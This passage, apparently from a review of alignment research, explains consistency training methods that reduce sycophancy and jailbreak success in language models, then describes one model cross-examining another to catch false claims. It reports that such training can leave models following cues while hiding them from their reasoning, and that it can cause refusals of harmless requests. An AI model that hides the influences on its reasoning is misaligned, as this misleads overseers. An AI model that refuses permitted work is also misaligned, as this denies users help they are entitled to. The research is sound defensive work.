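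The question has six options, so the random remark would have favoured D about one time in six. The target would still have been the same reasoning, and the model would have learned from a case in which it agrees with the user. Such cases would be rare if the cue always named a wrong option. With four options per question and 80% of the clean answers correct, the target would match the suggestion in only about 7% of the pairs, compared with 25% for a random cue. The model could then learn that the option a user suggests is probably wrong and avoid it even when the user is right. Chua and colleagues want the reasoning to be uncorrelated with the cue, and this would make the two negatively correlated. Always choosing a wrong option would also require an answer key.

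To keep the model from learning to ignore only one wording of the suggestion, the researchers had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of it. They also varied its position in the prompt and added a negated version, in which the user says what the answer is *not*. The paper's template for the negated version names the correct option, which would again require an answer key. But the published example rules out a wrong option, so the template may contain an error.

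Later variants match the model's internal activations instead of its words, as in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), or train on responses the model gives during training, as in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026).

### Measuring the effect of a cue

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 pairs, half with reasoning and half with only an answer. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions paired with the model's own replies so that the model would keep following instructions. They ran the fine-tuning eight times and averaged the results.

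Further training on a model's own outputs might change its behaviour even without biased prompts. The control model for measuring this effect was trained on clean prompts paired with clean responses, with the same amount of text and the same instruction data as in bias-augmented training.

BCT's training included only the suggested-answer bias, while the tests covered that bias and eight others. For most biases, the tests used 600 questions from four datasets not used in training, on logic, academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The results therefore show whether the training carries over to new tasks and, for eight of the biases, to new cues.

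In the tests, the cue always favours a wrong option $w$. The biased reasoning rate (BRR) is

$$\text{BRR}=P(\text{model picks }w\mid\text{biased prompt})-P(\text{model picks }w\mid\text{clean prompt})$$

The subtraction removes cases where the model would have made the same mistake anyway. GPT-3.5 chose the suggested wrong option 35.5% of the time, but it also chose that option on 12.5% of clean prompts, so its BRR was 23 percentage points. After BCT, it chose the suggested option 15.6% of the time. The baseline is always the original model's rate, so the BRR fell to about 3 points. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) avoids the subtraction by suggesting only options that the model did not choose on the clean prompt.

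Two of the biases don't favour any particular option. For "Are you sure?", the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer, and for position bias, it is how often the model's choice changes when two responses swap places.

The BRR counts only changes in the answer. Chua and colleagues treat it as a measure of unfaithful reasoning because the answers they read rarely acknowledged the cue. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Either way, a lower BRR shows that the cue affects the answers less.

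### Results on nine biases

The table gives the biased reasoning rates in percentage points. The results are from 2024, on a model OpenAI has long since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how biased today's models are.

| Bias | What the prompt contains | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | The user says which option they think is right | 23 | 16 | 3 |
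| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct first answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Post hoc | A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong example | The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong argument | Somebody else's reasoning for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares | A square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong option in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 |
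| Hindsight | Good bets win and bad bets lose in the examples, but not in the question | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact | A remark about the first letter of a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Position | Two responses to compare, in either order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight not used in training | | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT removed 86% of the effect of the bias used in training. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 48.0% before training to 59.0% after, almost the same as the trained model's 59.4% on clean prompts. The trained model still followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than the 12.5% baseline, so there is no sign that it had learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

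BCT reduced the average rate across the other eight biases from 43 to 27, or by 37%. But the rate also fell to 38 in the control, which was trained without biased prompts. So about 5 of the 16 points may come from further training on the model's own outputs, and 11 from consistency. For the black squares bias, more than half of the improvement also appears in the control.

Transfer to other biases depends heavily on variety in the training prompts. When Chua and colleagues used only one version of the suggested answer, the average rate on the other biases fell to 80% of its original value, compared with 63% for full BCT and 88% for the control, so most of BCT's advantage over the control disappeared. The amount of BCT data mattered much less. With only 2,000 biased prompts among 100,000 training examples, the rate still fell to 66% of its original value.

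The targets also didn't need to contain much reasoning. The team trained another version of the model in which the biased prompts were paired only with answers, then tested it with written reasoning. Its average rate was 29.9, compared with 26.6 for the version trained with reasoning. The team suggests that similar mechanisms produce biased answers and biased reasoning.

The "Are you sure?" test includes only questions that the model answered correctly at first, so any change of answer counts as a failure. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score of zero. The fall from 50 to 17 therefore shows that BCT makes the model less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure, but not whether the model still corrects a wrong one.

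### Where the training did not carry over

BCT did not help with position bias. The rate fell from 51 to 49 with BCT, but it fell to 48 with the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore.

The wrong argument remained the strongest cue, with a rate of 67 before training and 59 after it. The user in these prompts claims no opinion on the argument and asks the model not to be biased by it, but GPT-3.5 still answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly before BCT and 18.2% after it. The other cues probably draw the model towards an option, whereas with the wrong argument it tends to copy flawed steps into its own reasoning, so learning to disregard a user's opinion may not help much.

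This seems to be a failure of transfer rather than a limit of the method itself. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied BCT to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using wrong arguments as the training cue. Both models then followed wrong arguments significantly less often, even on a much harder set of questions. But on average across the other biases, the training helped Llama and not GPT-OSS, mainly because GPT-OSS became more likely to defend a wrong answer that appeared as its own earlier reply.

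BCT also didn't make GPT-3.5 more consistent across paraphrases, although ignoring how a question is phrased is an invariance, like ignoring the user's opinion, which BCT trains. Chua and colleagues rewrote each question in ten ways and measured the spread of the answers as entropy, which is 0 bits if all ten agree and 1.16 bits if seven are A, two B and one C. The average was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 for both the BCT model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower score was possible.

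### Biased reasoning that looks sound

Some biased reasoning is easy to spot. In one response, GPT-3.5 said gamma rays have the shortest wavelength, then chose a list that began with infrared. In other cases, the reasoning is coherent but supports the wrong answer. When asked what is most likely to produce economic growth, the model argued that a falling stock of capital goods can mean businesses are investing in newer and more efficient technology. The correct answer was investment tax credits.

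Coherent biased reasoning is a problem for training on human ratings because raters who can't check the claims may reward a persuasive defence of a wrong answer, and the model would then learn to produce more of them. Chua and colleagues tested whether BCT reduced coherent biased reasoning or only the incoherent kind. Of 971 responses to MMLU questions, 439 followed the cue. The researchers rated these for coherence on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written each one, and counted a score of 4 or 5 as coherent.

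| Model | Coherent biased reasoning | Incoherent biased reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 24.1% | 51.3% |
| Control | 21.9% | 24.7% | 46.6% |
| BCT | 15.1% | 20.8% | 35.9% |

The coherent cases fell by 44% and the incoherent ones by 14%, a drop within the margin of error. So BCT had its largest effect on the cases human reviewers would be least likely to catch. The team could judge coherence but often couldn't tell whether an answer was correct, which is the situation the method is meant for.

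BCT reduces the number of biased answers, but it may make the remaining ones harder to recognise from the model's reasoning. The model generates the target response from a prompt without the cue, so the target never mentions it. Training therefore penalises mentioning the cue as well as following it, and the model could learn to leave the cue out of its reasoning while still following it. In Chua and colleagues' data, among answers that followed a suggestion, the model acknowledged its influence in 4% of 84 cases before BCT and in none of 42 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Imran and colleagues found a clearer effect in both of their models. BCT substantially reduced how often the reasoning mentioned the cue when the cue had changed the answer, and control training on clean prompts didn't explain the drop.

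### Effects on accuracy and instructions

On clean prompts, accuracy was 62.9% for the original model, 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% for the control, so the small loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the biased prompts. On MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, the BCT model scored 8.41 out of 10 and the original scored 8.35.

BCT has had similar results with newer models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* reports that it made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models more resistant to wrong suggestions without lowering their MMLU scores.

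Chua and colleagues also tested the model on tasks where they most expected the training to do harm, those that require going along with something that looks like a mistake. One asks the model to repeat a text exactly, including its small errors. Accuracy on three such tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. The researchers suspect the model had begun to ignore instructions that seem misleading. But most of the drop came from one task, and accuracy at copying hardly changed.

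### Missing clean prompts and wrong clean answers

BCT needs a version of the prompt without the bias. If the bias comes from a suggested answer, one can delete the suggestion. Deletion can't remove position bias, because the two responses have to appear in some order. Other cues are spread throughout the text, such as a user's political views, which may show in their choice of words without any one sentence stating them. Imran and colleagues designed their method partly for cases where no clean prompt exists.

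The model's answer to a clean prompt may be wrong. On the training questions, GPT-3.5's reasoned answers to clean prompts were correct between 58.6% and 91.1% of the time, depending on the dataset. About two in five targets from BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest dataset, ended in a wrong answer. BCT trains the model to keep those wrong answers just as it keeps the correct ones.

The BRR would not reveal the problem either. Suppose a model wrongly answers B on the clean prompt, and the test then suggests C, which is also wrong. If the model stays with B, it counts as unbiased, because the test measures how well the model resists the cue, regardless of what it answers instead.

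Clean responses can have worse faults than factual errors. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training can amplify sycophancy instead of reducing it.

### Suggestions worth following

BCT's invariance constraint is sound only if the cue carries no information about the answer. Choosing the cued option at random guarantees this during training, but real users often know something about the questions they ask, so their cues can be informative.

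Suppose a model gives 60% to A, 20% to B and 10% each to C and D. A user suggests B. If users picked options at random, the model should keep its probabilities as they are. But suppose this user is right 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B should rise to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.1}=\frac{0.14}{0.22}\approx 64\%$$

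and the model should switch to B. A model that has learned from BCT that suggestions are worthless would stay with A, which now has only a 27% chance of being right. Its behaviour would be consistent, but it would have thrown away good evidence.

Chua and colleagues biased every test prompt towards a wrong answer, so their results can't show whether the model still accepts correct suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this with BCT and three related methods on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took questions that a model answered wrongly on the clean prompt and suggested either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was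 about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

Wrong clean answers contribute to this loss. In the training data of Gupta and colleagues, the cue happened to match the correct option for 239 of the 1,213 questions. Gemma's own clean answer was wrong for 144 of those, so training on it taught the model to reject a correct suggestion.

The models in these tests answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The drawback might be smaller for a model that reasons first, because it could examine a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it. Gupta and colleagues also tried making the targets depend on whether the cue was correct, but this mostly made the models worse at resisting wrong cues. It also requires knowing the correct answers, which BCT was designed not to need.

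## Consistency training on activations and on the model's own responses

BCT trains a model to reproduce one fixed response when a cue appears in the prompt. Later methods also use the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as the standard, but they change what must match it or whose text the model trains on.

| Method | What should match on the two prompts | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
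| BCT | The response, word for word | A response it wrote earlier to the clean prompt |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Internal activations | The prompts alone |
| On-policy consistency training (OPCT) | The probability of each next token | Its current responses to the biased prompt |
| Rate matching | How often the answer follows the cue | Its current responses to both prompts |

### Matching activations

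A cue can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first tested the effect of blocking that change. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on clean prompts and copied them over its activations on the biased prompts. Doing this at every layer and prompt position raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Copying a single middle layer raised it only to 65%.

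ACT trains the model to produce such activations by itself. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(x)$ be the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $x$. With $\tilde x$ for the biased prompt and $\theta_0$ for the weights before training, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

The average covers all layers, but only the tokens in the longest ending that the two prompts share. Suppose the biased prompt begins with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then asks what 2 + 2 is. The shared ending is the question and its options. Its activations differ between the prompts because the model has already read the user's opinion in the biased one. If the opinion came last, the prompts might share only a closing marker, leaving ACT few activations to match. Irpan and colleagues had tried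 matching every position, but training became unstable.

The table compares ACT with BCT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. It shows the percentage of the time each model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested, and its percentage accuracy on MMLU questions without suggestions.

| Model | Avoided: before | ACT | BCT | MMLU: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
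| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The suggestions in training were always wrong, whereas Chua and colleagues chose them at random. Some of BCT's gain could therefore come from learning to avoid whatever the user suggests.

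### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse, for example by framing it as role play. Here, the clean prompt is the harmful request alone, and the biased prompt adds the framing. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the biased one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

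Two tests then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded, and two others measured how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
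| | ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| | BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| | BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks on Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. One likely reason is that every training target was a refusal, so the model could fit the data by refusing more requests of every kind. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers to the training data would solve this, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation. The sets of harmless test requests are also small (86 and 105 requests) and unlike ordinary use.

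ACT blocked fewer jailbreaks but caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Training Gemini with both methods at once gave about the same results as BCT alone.

### Fresh and stale targets

Irpan and colleagues also argue that a model should write its own training targets because a fixed dataset goes stale in two ways. The developer may change its guidelines, so the old responses teach an outdated policy. The responses may also come from a weaker model, so training on them makes the new model worse. BCT avoids both problems by generating new targets from the current model, and ACT avoids them by using no response text.

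The first benefit follows from the design if the current model already follows the new guidelines on clean prompts. The evidence for the second is mixed. When the team trained Gemini on sycophancy targets from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training it on its own targets lowered accuracy only to 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiment, the older targets came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was only one generation older. The model trained on them answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 73.1% for the model trained on fresh targets, but it also let more jailbreaks through. Old targets seem to do serious harm only when a much weaker model wrote them.

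### Conflicting results on open models

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, got a very different ranking. They added one method that matches attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and another that matches activations inside the blocks that process each token separately. On five open models, biased reasoning on new cues fell to an average of 78% of its original rate after BCT, 19% after matching activations inside those blocks, 4% after ACT, and 1.9% after matching attention weights.

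BCT also failed to reduce jailbreaks in Gautam and colleagues' tests. For Gemma 3 27B, the success rate on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%, while in Irpan's experiment BCT cut it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, since Gautam and colleagues had only 65 to 175 usable requests per model, with four framings each. Neither study isolates the cause, so we can't safely conclude that either method is generally better.

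Matching attention reduced jailbreaks on average, from 35% to 27% on ClearHarm. But it made Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything, much easier to jailbreak. Success rates on the three tests rose from 2–6% to 22–27%. The near-removal of sycophancy also carried over poorly to a different test from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy. The methods reduced the rate there only from 90% to between 78% and 84%.

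Matching activations also can't help when an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's own reply. The tokens shared with the original prompt come before the added words, so their activations already match. BCT trains the model on the reply itself and reduced the effect of these attacks to zero.

Making a model consistent in one respect can change its behaviour elsewhere. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. The training worked, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

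### Training on the model's own responses

In BCT, the model always trains on text that it wrote without seeing the cue. When it later meets a cue, it may begin its reasoning with "The user thinks the answer is D", and nothing in training has shown it how to continue from there. Another team therefore developed on-policy consistency training (OPCT) in 2026. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model as it currently is. For a clean prompt $x$ and a biased prompt $\tilde x$, the procedure is:

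1. The model writes a response $\hat y$ to the biased prompt.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt followed by the same response, and gives a probability to every token in it.
3. The loss compares the two probabilities of each token.
4. Training makes tokens less likely if the model favours them more than the teacher does.

With $\theta'$ for the teacher's weights, the quantity to minimise is

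$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid\tilde x,\hat y_{<t})}{p_{\theta'}(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $\hat y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$. Suppose the user has suggested B, and the model is about to choose between A and B. It gives B 60%, while the teacher, who hasn't seen the suggestion, gives it 10%. Writing B then costs $\log(0.6/0.1)=1.79$, and writing A costs $\log(0.4/0.9)=-0.81$. The average is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75, which falls to zero when the two distributions agree.

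Summed over a whole response, these terms equal the KL divergence between the model's responses to the biased prompt and the teacher's responses to the clean one. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) derives this for a related method and notes that the equality holds only if the model itself generated the text in response to the altered prompt. With fixed text, the sum only approximates the divergence.

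There are two reasons to expect this kind of training to make a model forget less. First, where the cue makes no difference, the two distributions already agree, so there is nothing to correct. BCT, by contrast, raises the probability of every token in its target, including arbitrary choices of wording, even after the model has learned to ignore the cue. Second, the model already assigns high probability to its own responses, so training on them needn't pull it towards unfamiliar phrasing. This advantage is smaller than usual here because BCT's targets also come from the model.

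### Sycophancy and safety warnings

The OPCT team tested sycophancy on Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. On average, the models chose the user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after supervised fine-tuning on fixed clean responses (essentially BCT), and 8.1% after OPCT. The average biased reasoning rate, which leaves out mistakes the models would have made anyway, fell from 9.7 points to 5.5 with supervised fine-tuning and to 2.4 with OPCT.

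In one example, a user asked which factor increases the risk of lung cancer and added that a leading expert says the answer is A, saturated fat. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant study and identified C (high-dose β-carotene supplements) as correct, but chose A because the user's expert had said so. After OPCT, it cited the study and answered C.

OPCT can also teach a model to act on information that is missing from the prompt. The teacher received a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the model was trained to respond similarly without it. Training used facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, and the tests covered warnings about animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT beat supervised fine-tuning on two of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b) and matched it on the other.

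The safety test counts a refusal as a pass, so the team also checked whether the models curtly refused harmless questions. After OPCT, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b scored at least as well on this check as before, but Llama's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1.

### Jailbreak resistance and lost capabilities

The team tested jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts and with an attacker model that learned from its failures against each target. BCT and OPCT both stopped nearly all the fixed prompts. The table gives, in percent, the results against the learning attacker on 83 harmful requests and the scores on tests of mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

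| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95 | 89.2 | 40.9 | 84.3 |
| | BCT | 16.9 | 87.6 | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| | OPCT | 0.0 | 88.6 | 43.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100 | 80.8 | 57.1 | 84.1 |
| | BCT | 12.0 | 57.4 | 16.7 | 76.9 |
| | OPCT | 1.2 | 59.2 | 37.9 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94 | 90.6 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
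| | BCT | 0.0 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| | OPCT | 0.0 | 88.4 | 57.6 | 62.1 |

OPCT was clearly more robust on the two Qwen models. BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence of robustness, because training had left the model barely able to do other tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the reply was specific and convincing, and a model that solves 7% of the mathematics problems may fail to write such a reply even when it doesn't refuse.

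The team writes in its summary that OPCT largely avoids losses such as a 28-point drop on MATH-500 under supervised fine-tuning. In the table, that drop is three times as large for gpt-oss-20b. But OPCT didn't always avoid such losses. Qwen3-8B lost about 22 points on MATH-500 and 19 on GPQA-Diamond under OPCT.

Some of BCT's damage may come from the settings. For gpt-oss-20b, the team ran BCT for nine passes over the data and OPCT for five, with a learning rate ten times higher for BCT. The settings can't explain all of the damage, because a single pass of supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy, at a lower learning rate, still lowered the same model's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT lowered them by at most about 7. Small faults in the data can matter too. In an earlier version of that experiment, some targets lacked their reasoning, which taught the model to skip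 reasoning, and its performance collapsed until the team removed those targets.

OPCT is also slower, because the model has to write new responses throughout training. The three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total, compared with about 2.5 hours for six supervised runs.

### Matching only how often the model follows the cue

Like BCT, OPCT in principle discourages a model from mentioning a cue, because a teacher that hasn't seen the user's suggestion assigns a low probability to "the user says D". But in one published response after OPCT, gpt-oss-20b still noted that the user wanted an argument for D, observed that D was wrong, and answered C.

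Imran and colleagues designed rate matching to avoid the problem. The model answers each prompt many times, and a program records whether each answer is the one the cue favours ($T=1$) or not ($T=0$). If this happens at rate $p_b$ on the biased prompt and $p_c$ on the clean one, the reward for a response to the biased prompt is

$$r=-(p_b-p_c)(T-p_b)$$

Suppose the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time on the clean prompt. Responses that follow the cue get −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and the others get 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. If the model starts picking the suggested option less often with the cue than on the clean prompt, the signs reverse. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so it doesn't penalize the model for mentioning the cue.

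Rate matching worked about as well as BCT on new kinds of cue for Llama 3.1 8B, and it also helped GPT-OSS-20B, which BCT did not. Neither model mentioned those cues significantly less often after rate matching. On the cue used in training, BCT reduced bias more than rate matching did, and GPT-OSS mentioned the cue less often after rate matching. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000, but rate matching generated 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in total.

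The target rate can also be an average over several prompts, even if none of them is clean. This could reduce position bias by pulling the rates for the two orders towards their average. Imran and colleagues used only the clean prompt as the reference in their experiments. Matching one rate also does not ensure correct answers, since a model could switch from the suggested wrong option to another wrong one.

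### Agents and production models

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) applies consistency training to agents, which act by calling software tools. The model should choose equivalent actions when the same tools have different interfaces. The penalty for disagreement is separate from the reward for correct calls, so that the model can't earn the reward by making the same wrong call every time.

Irpan and colleagues think BCT would be easier than ACT to use in production, because it doesn't require access to activations during training. Their Gemini results come from an experimental fine-tuning run, so we can't infer from them whether the public version of the model had this training.

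### When the clean response is bad

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on the reference prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that the methods could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so of the harmful requests, they kept only those the model had refused. That filter is a form of supervision, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good response, and their results can't show what happens without it. Gautam and colleagues found that filtering made little difference in one experiment, but almost all the clean responses in that experiment were already acceptable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* examines the harder case of models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

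Training can reduce sycophancy even when some clean answers are wrong, but OPCT, like BCT, can't correct those answers. The OPCT team says that its method can't add knowledge the teacher lacks, and one of its training examples shows this. The question asks what a lighter object hue can lead to, and the user is confident that the answer is D, the ability to see yourself in it better. D is wrong, as is every suggestion in the data by design. But the teacher, which never saw the suggestion, also answers D, so training gives the model no reason to change its answer.

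## One model cross-examining another to detect factual errors

When a model gives the same wrong answer with and without a cue, comparing the answers can't reveal the mistake, but asking a different question on the same subject might. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model (the examiner) question another (the examinee) about a claim the examinee had made. They expected a false claim to be inconsistent with the examinee's other answers, much as a witness may contradict a false story under questioning in court. They treat such an inconsistency as a sign of the examinee's uncertainty about the claim, though it doesn't prove the claim false.

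### Three stages of an examination

In the preprint's main example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examination then goes as follows:

1. **Setup.** The researchers give the examiner the claim and ask for questions that would test it. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife was, whether Hera is associated with marriage, and whether any other gods are. The examinee answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, that Zeus's wife was Hera, that she is the goddess of marriage, and that Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia also have a connection with it.
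2. **Follow-up questions.** The examiner reads the answers and states whether it has more questions. Here it asks about the role of Hymenaeus, and the examinee confirms that he is considered the god of marriage. This stage repeats until the examiner has no more questions, or for at most five turns.
3. **Verdict.** The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. In this case it decides that the claim is incorrect. If an examiner gives neither verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

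The example is ambiguous because Hera was a goddess of marriage, so the claim is false only if "god" excludes goddesses. The published version of the paper instead uses the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. The contradiction about Hera also came from the first question, which only restated the claim.

### How the researchers tested it

Cohen and colleagues used three pairings of examiner and examinee. GPT-3 examined itself, GPT-3.5-turbo examined itself, and GPT-3.5-turbo examined LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. When a model examines itself, it plays the two roles under different prompts. They didn't use LLaMA as an examiner because it worked poorly in that role.

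The claims came from 1,000 questions in each of four datasets. LAMA has fill-in-the-blank facts, TriviaQA has trivia questions, Natural Questions has queries from real users, and PopQA includes many questions on little-known people and works. The researchers labelled each claim by comparing it with the reference answer, manually reviewed those marked false, and removed ambiguous claims.

They compared cross-examination with four simpler methods:

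- asking the model "Are you sure?" after its claim, and rejecting the claim if it answers no
- telling the model in advance to answer "I don't know" if it is unsure
- doing the same with examples in the prompt, including questions the model had got wrong
- multiplying the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and rejecting claims below a threshold tuned on other questions

They could use only the first two with GPT-3.5-turbo, which didn't reveal its token probabilities and often misunderstood the prompt with examples.

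The measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{false claims rejected}}{\text{all claims rejected}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{false claims rejected}}{\text{all false claims}}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

On PopQA, 54.4% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims were false, or 544 out of 1,000. The examiner's best version rejected about 457 of these, for a recall of 84%. It also rejected about 68 true claims, so its precision was 457/525, or 87%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.4%.

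### Results

The table gives F1 scores in percent for GPT-3.5-turbo examining itself. For the last row, the researchers examined each claim three times and rejected it if at least two of the examinations ended in rejection. The top row is calculated from the share of false claims in each dataset. An asterisk marks three scores recalculated from precision and recall, because the printed F1 doesn't match those values.

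| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every claim | 32.1 | 37.1 | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| "Are you sure?" | 38.6 | 29.2 | 43.3 | 49.1* |
| "I don't know" | 50.7 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Examination without follow-ups | 75.1 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| One examination | 77.2* | 76.8 | 74.7* | 80.2 |
| Majority of three examinations | 80.8 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 85.4 |

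Cohen and colleagues highlight an F1 of 85.4 on PopQA, compared with at most 65.2 for the baselines. However, rejecting every claim would score 70.5, because F1 gives no credit for accepting true claims and most of these claims are false. LLaMA-7B was wrong on about three quarters of PopQA, so rejecting all its claims would score 85.8, more than the 82.5 from taking the majority verdict of three examinations.

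The claims the examiner accepted are better evidence that the method works. When GPT-3.5-turbo examined its own claims on PopQA, 81.7% of those it accepted were true, compared with 45.6% of all its claims, and it accepted 85% of the true ones. Keeping only the accepted claims would therefore leave far fewer errors and lose relatively few correct answers.

Taking the majority verdict of three examinations raised F1 by 3 to 10 points across the pairings and datasets. The value of follow-up questions is less certain. Compared with a single examination, removing them lowered F1 in all twelve combinations of pairing and dataset, but usually by little (0.2 to 3.9 points). Cohen and colleagues report a larger loss because they compare against the majority of three. For GPT-3 on Natural Questions, for example, they report a drop from 78.0 to 68.3, but a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5.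 The version without follow-ups was presumably also a single run, since the three examinations differ only in their randomly sampled follow-up questions. Follow-ups may still matter more than the single-examination comparison suggests, because they supply the variety that makes a majority vote useful.

The team also told the models to give wrong answers deliberately, then examined those claims. With a majority of three, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 87–99% of them. These claims are easier to catch than unintended mistakes because the examined model can often give the right answer, as with the claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. The test can't measure false alarms because every claim is meant to be false, although one of them, that red velvet is a type of cake, is true.

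In a further test, GPT-3 was given three Wikipedia passages to read before answering Natural Questions, which raised its accuracy from 50.1% to 66.4%. With GPT-3 as the examiner, precision rose from 79.3% to 87.5% and recall stayed about the same. Precision usually falls when fewer claims are false, so the examiner also raised fewer false alarms.

### What the examiners asked

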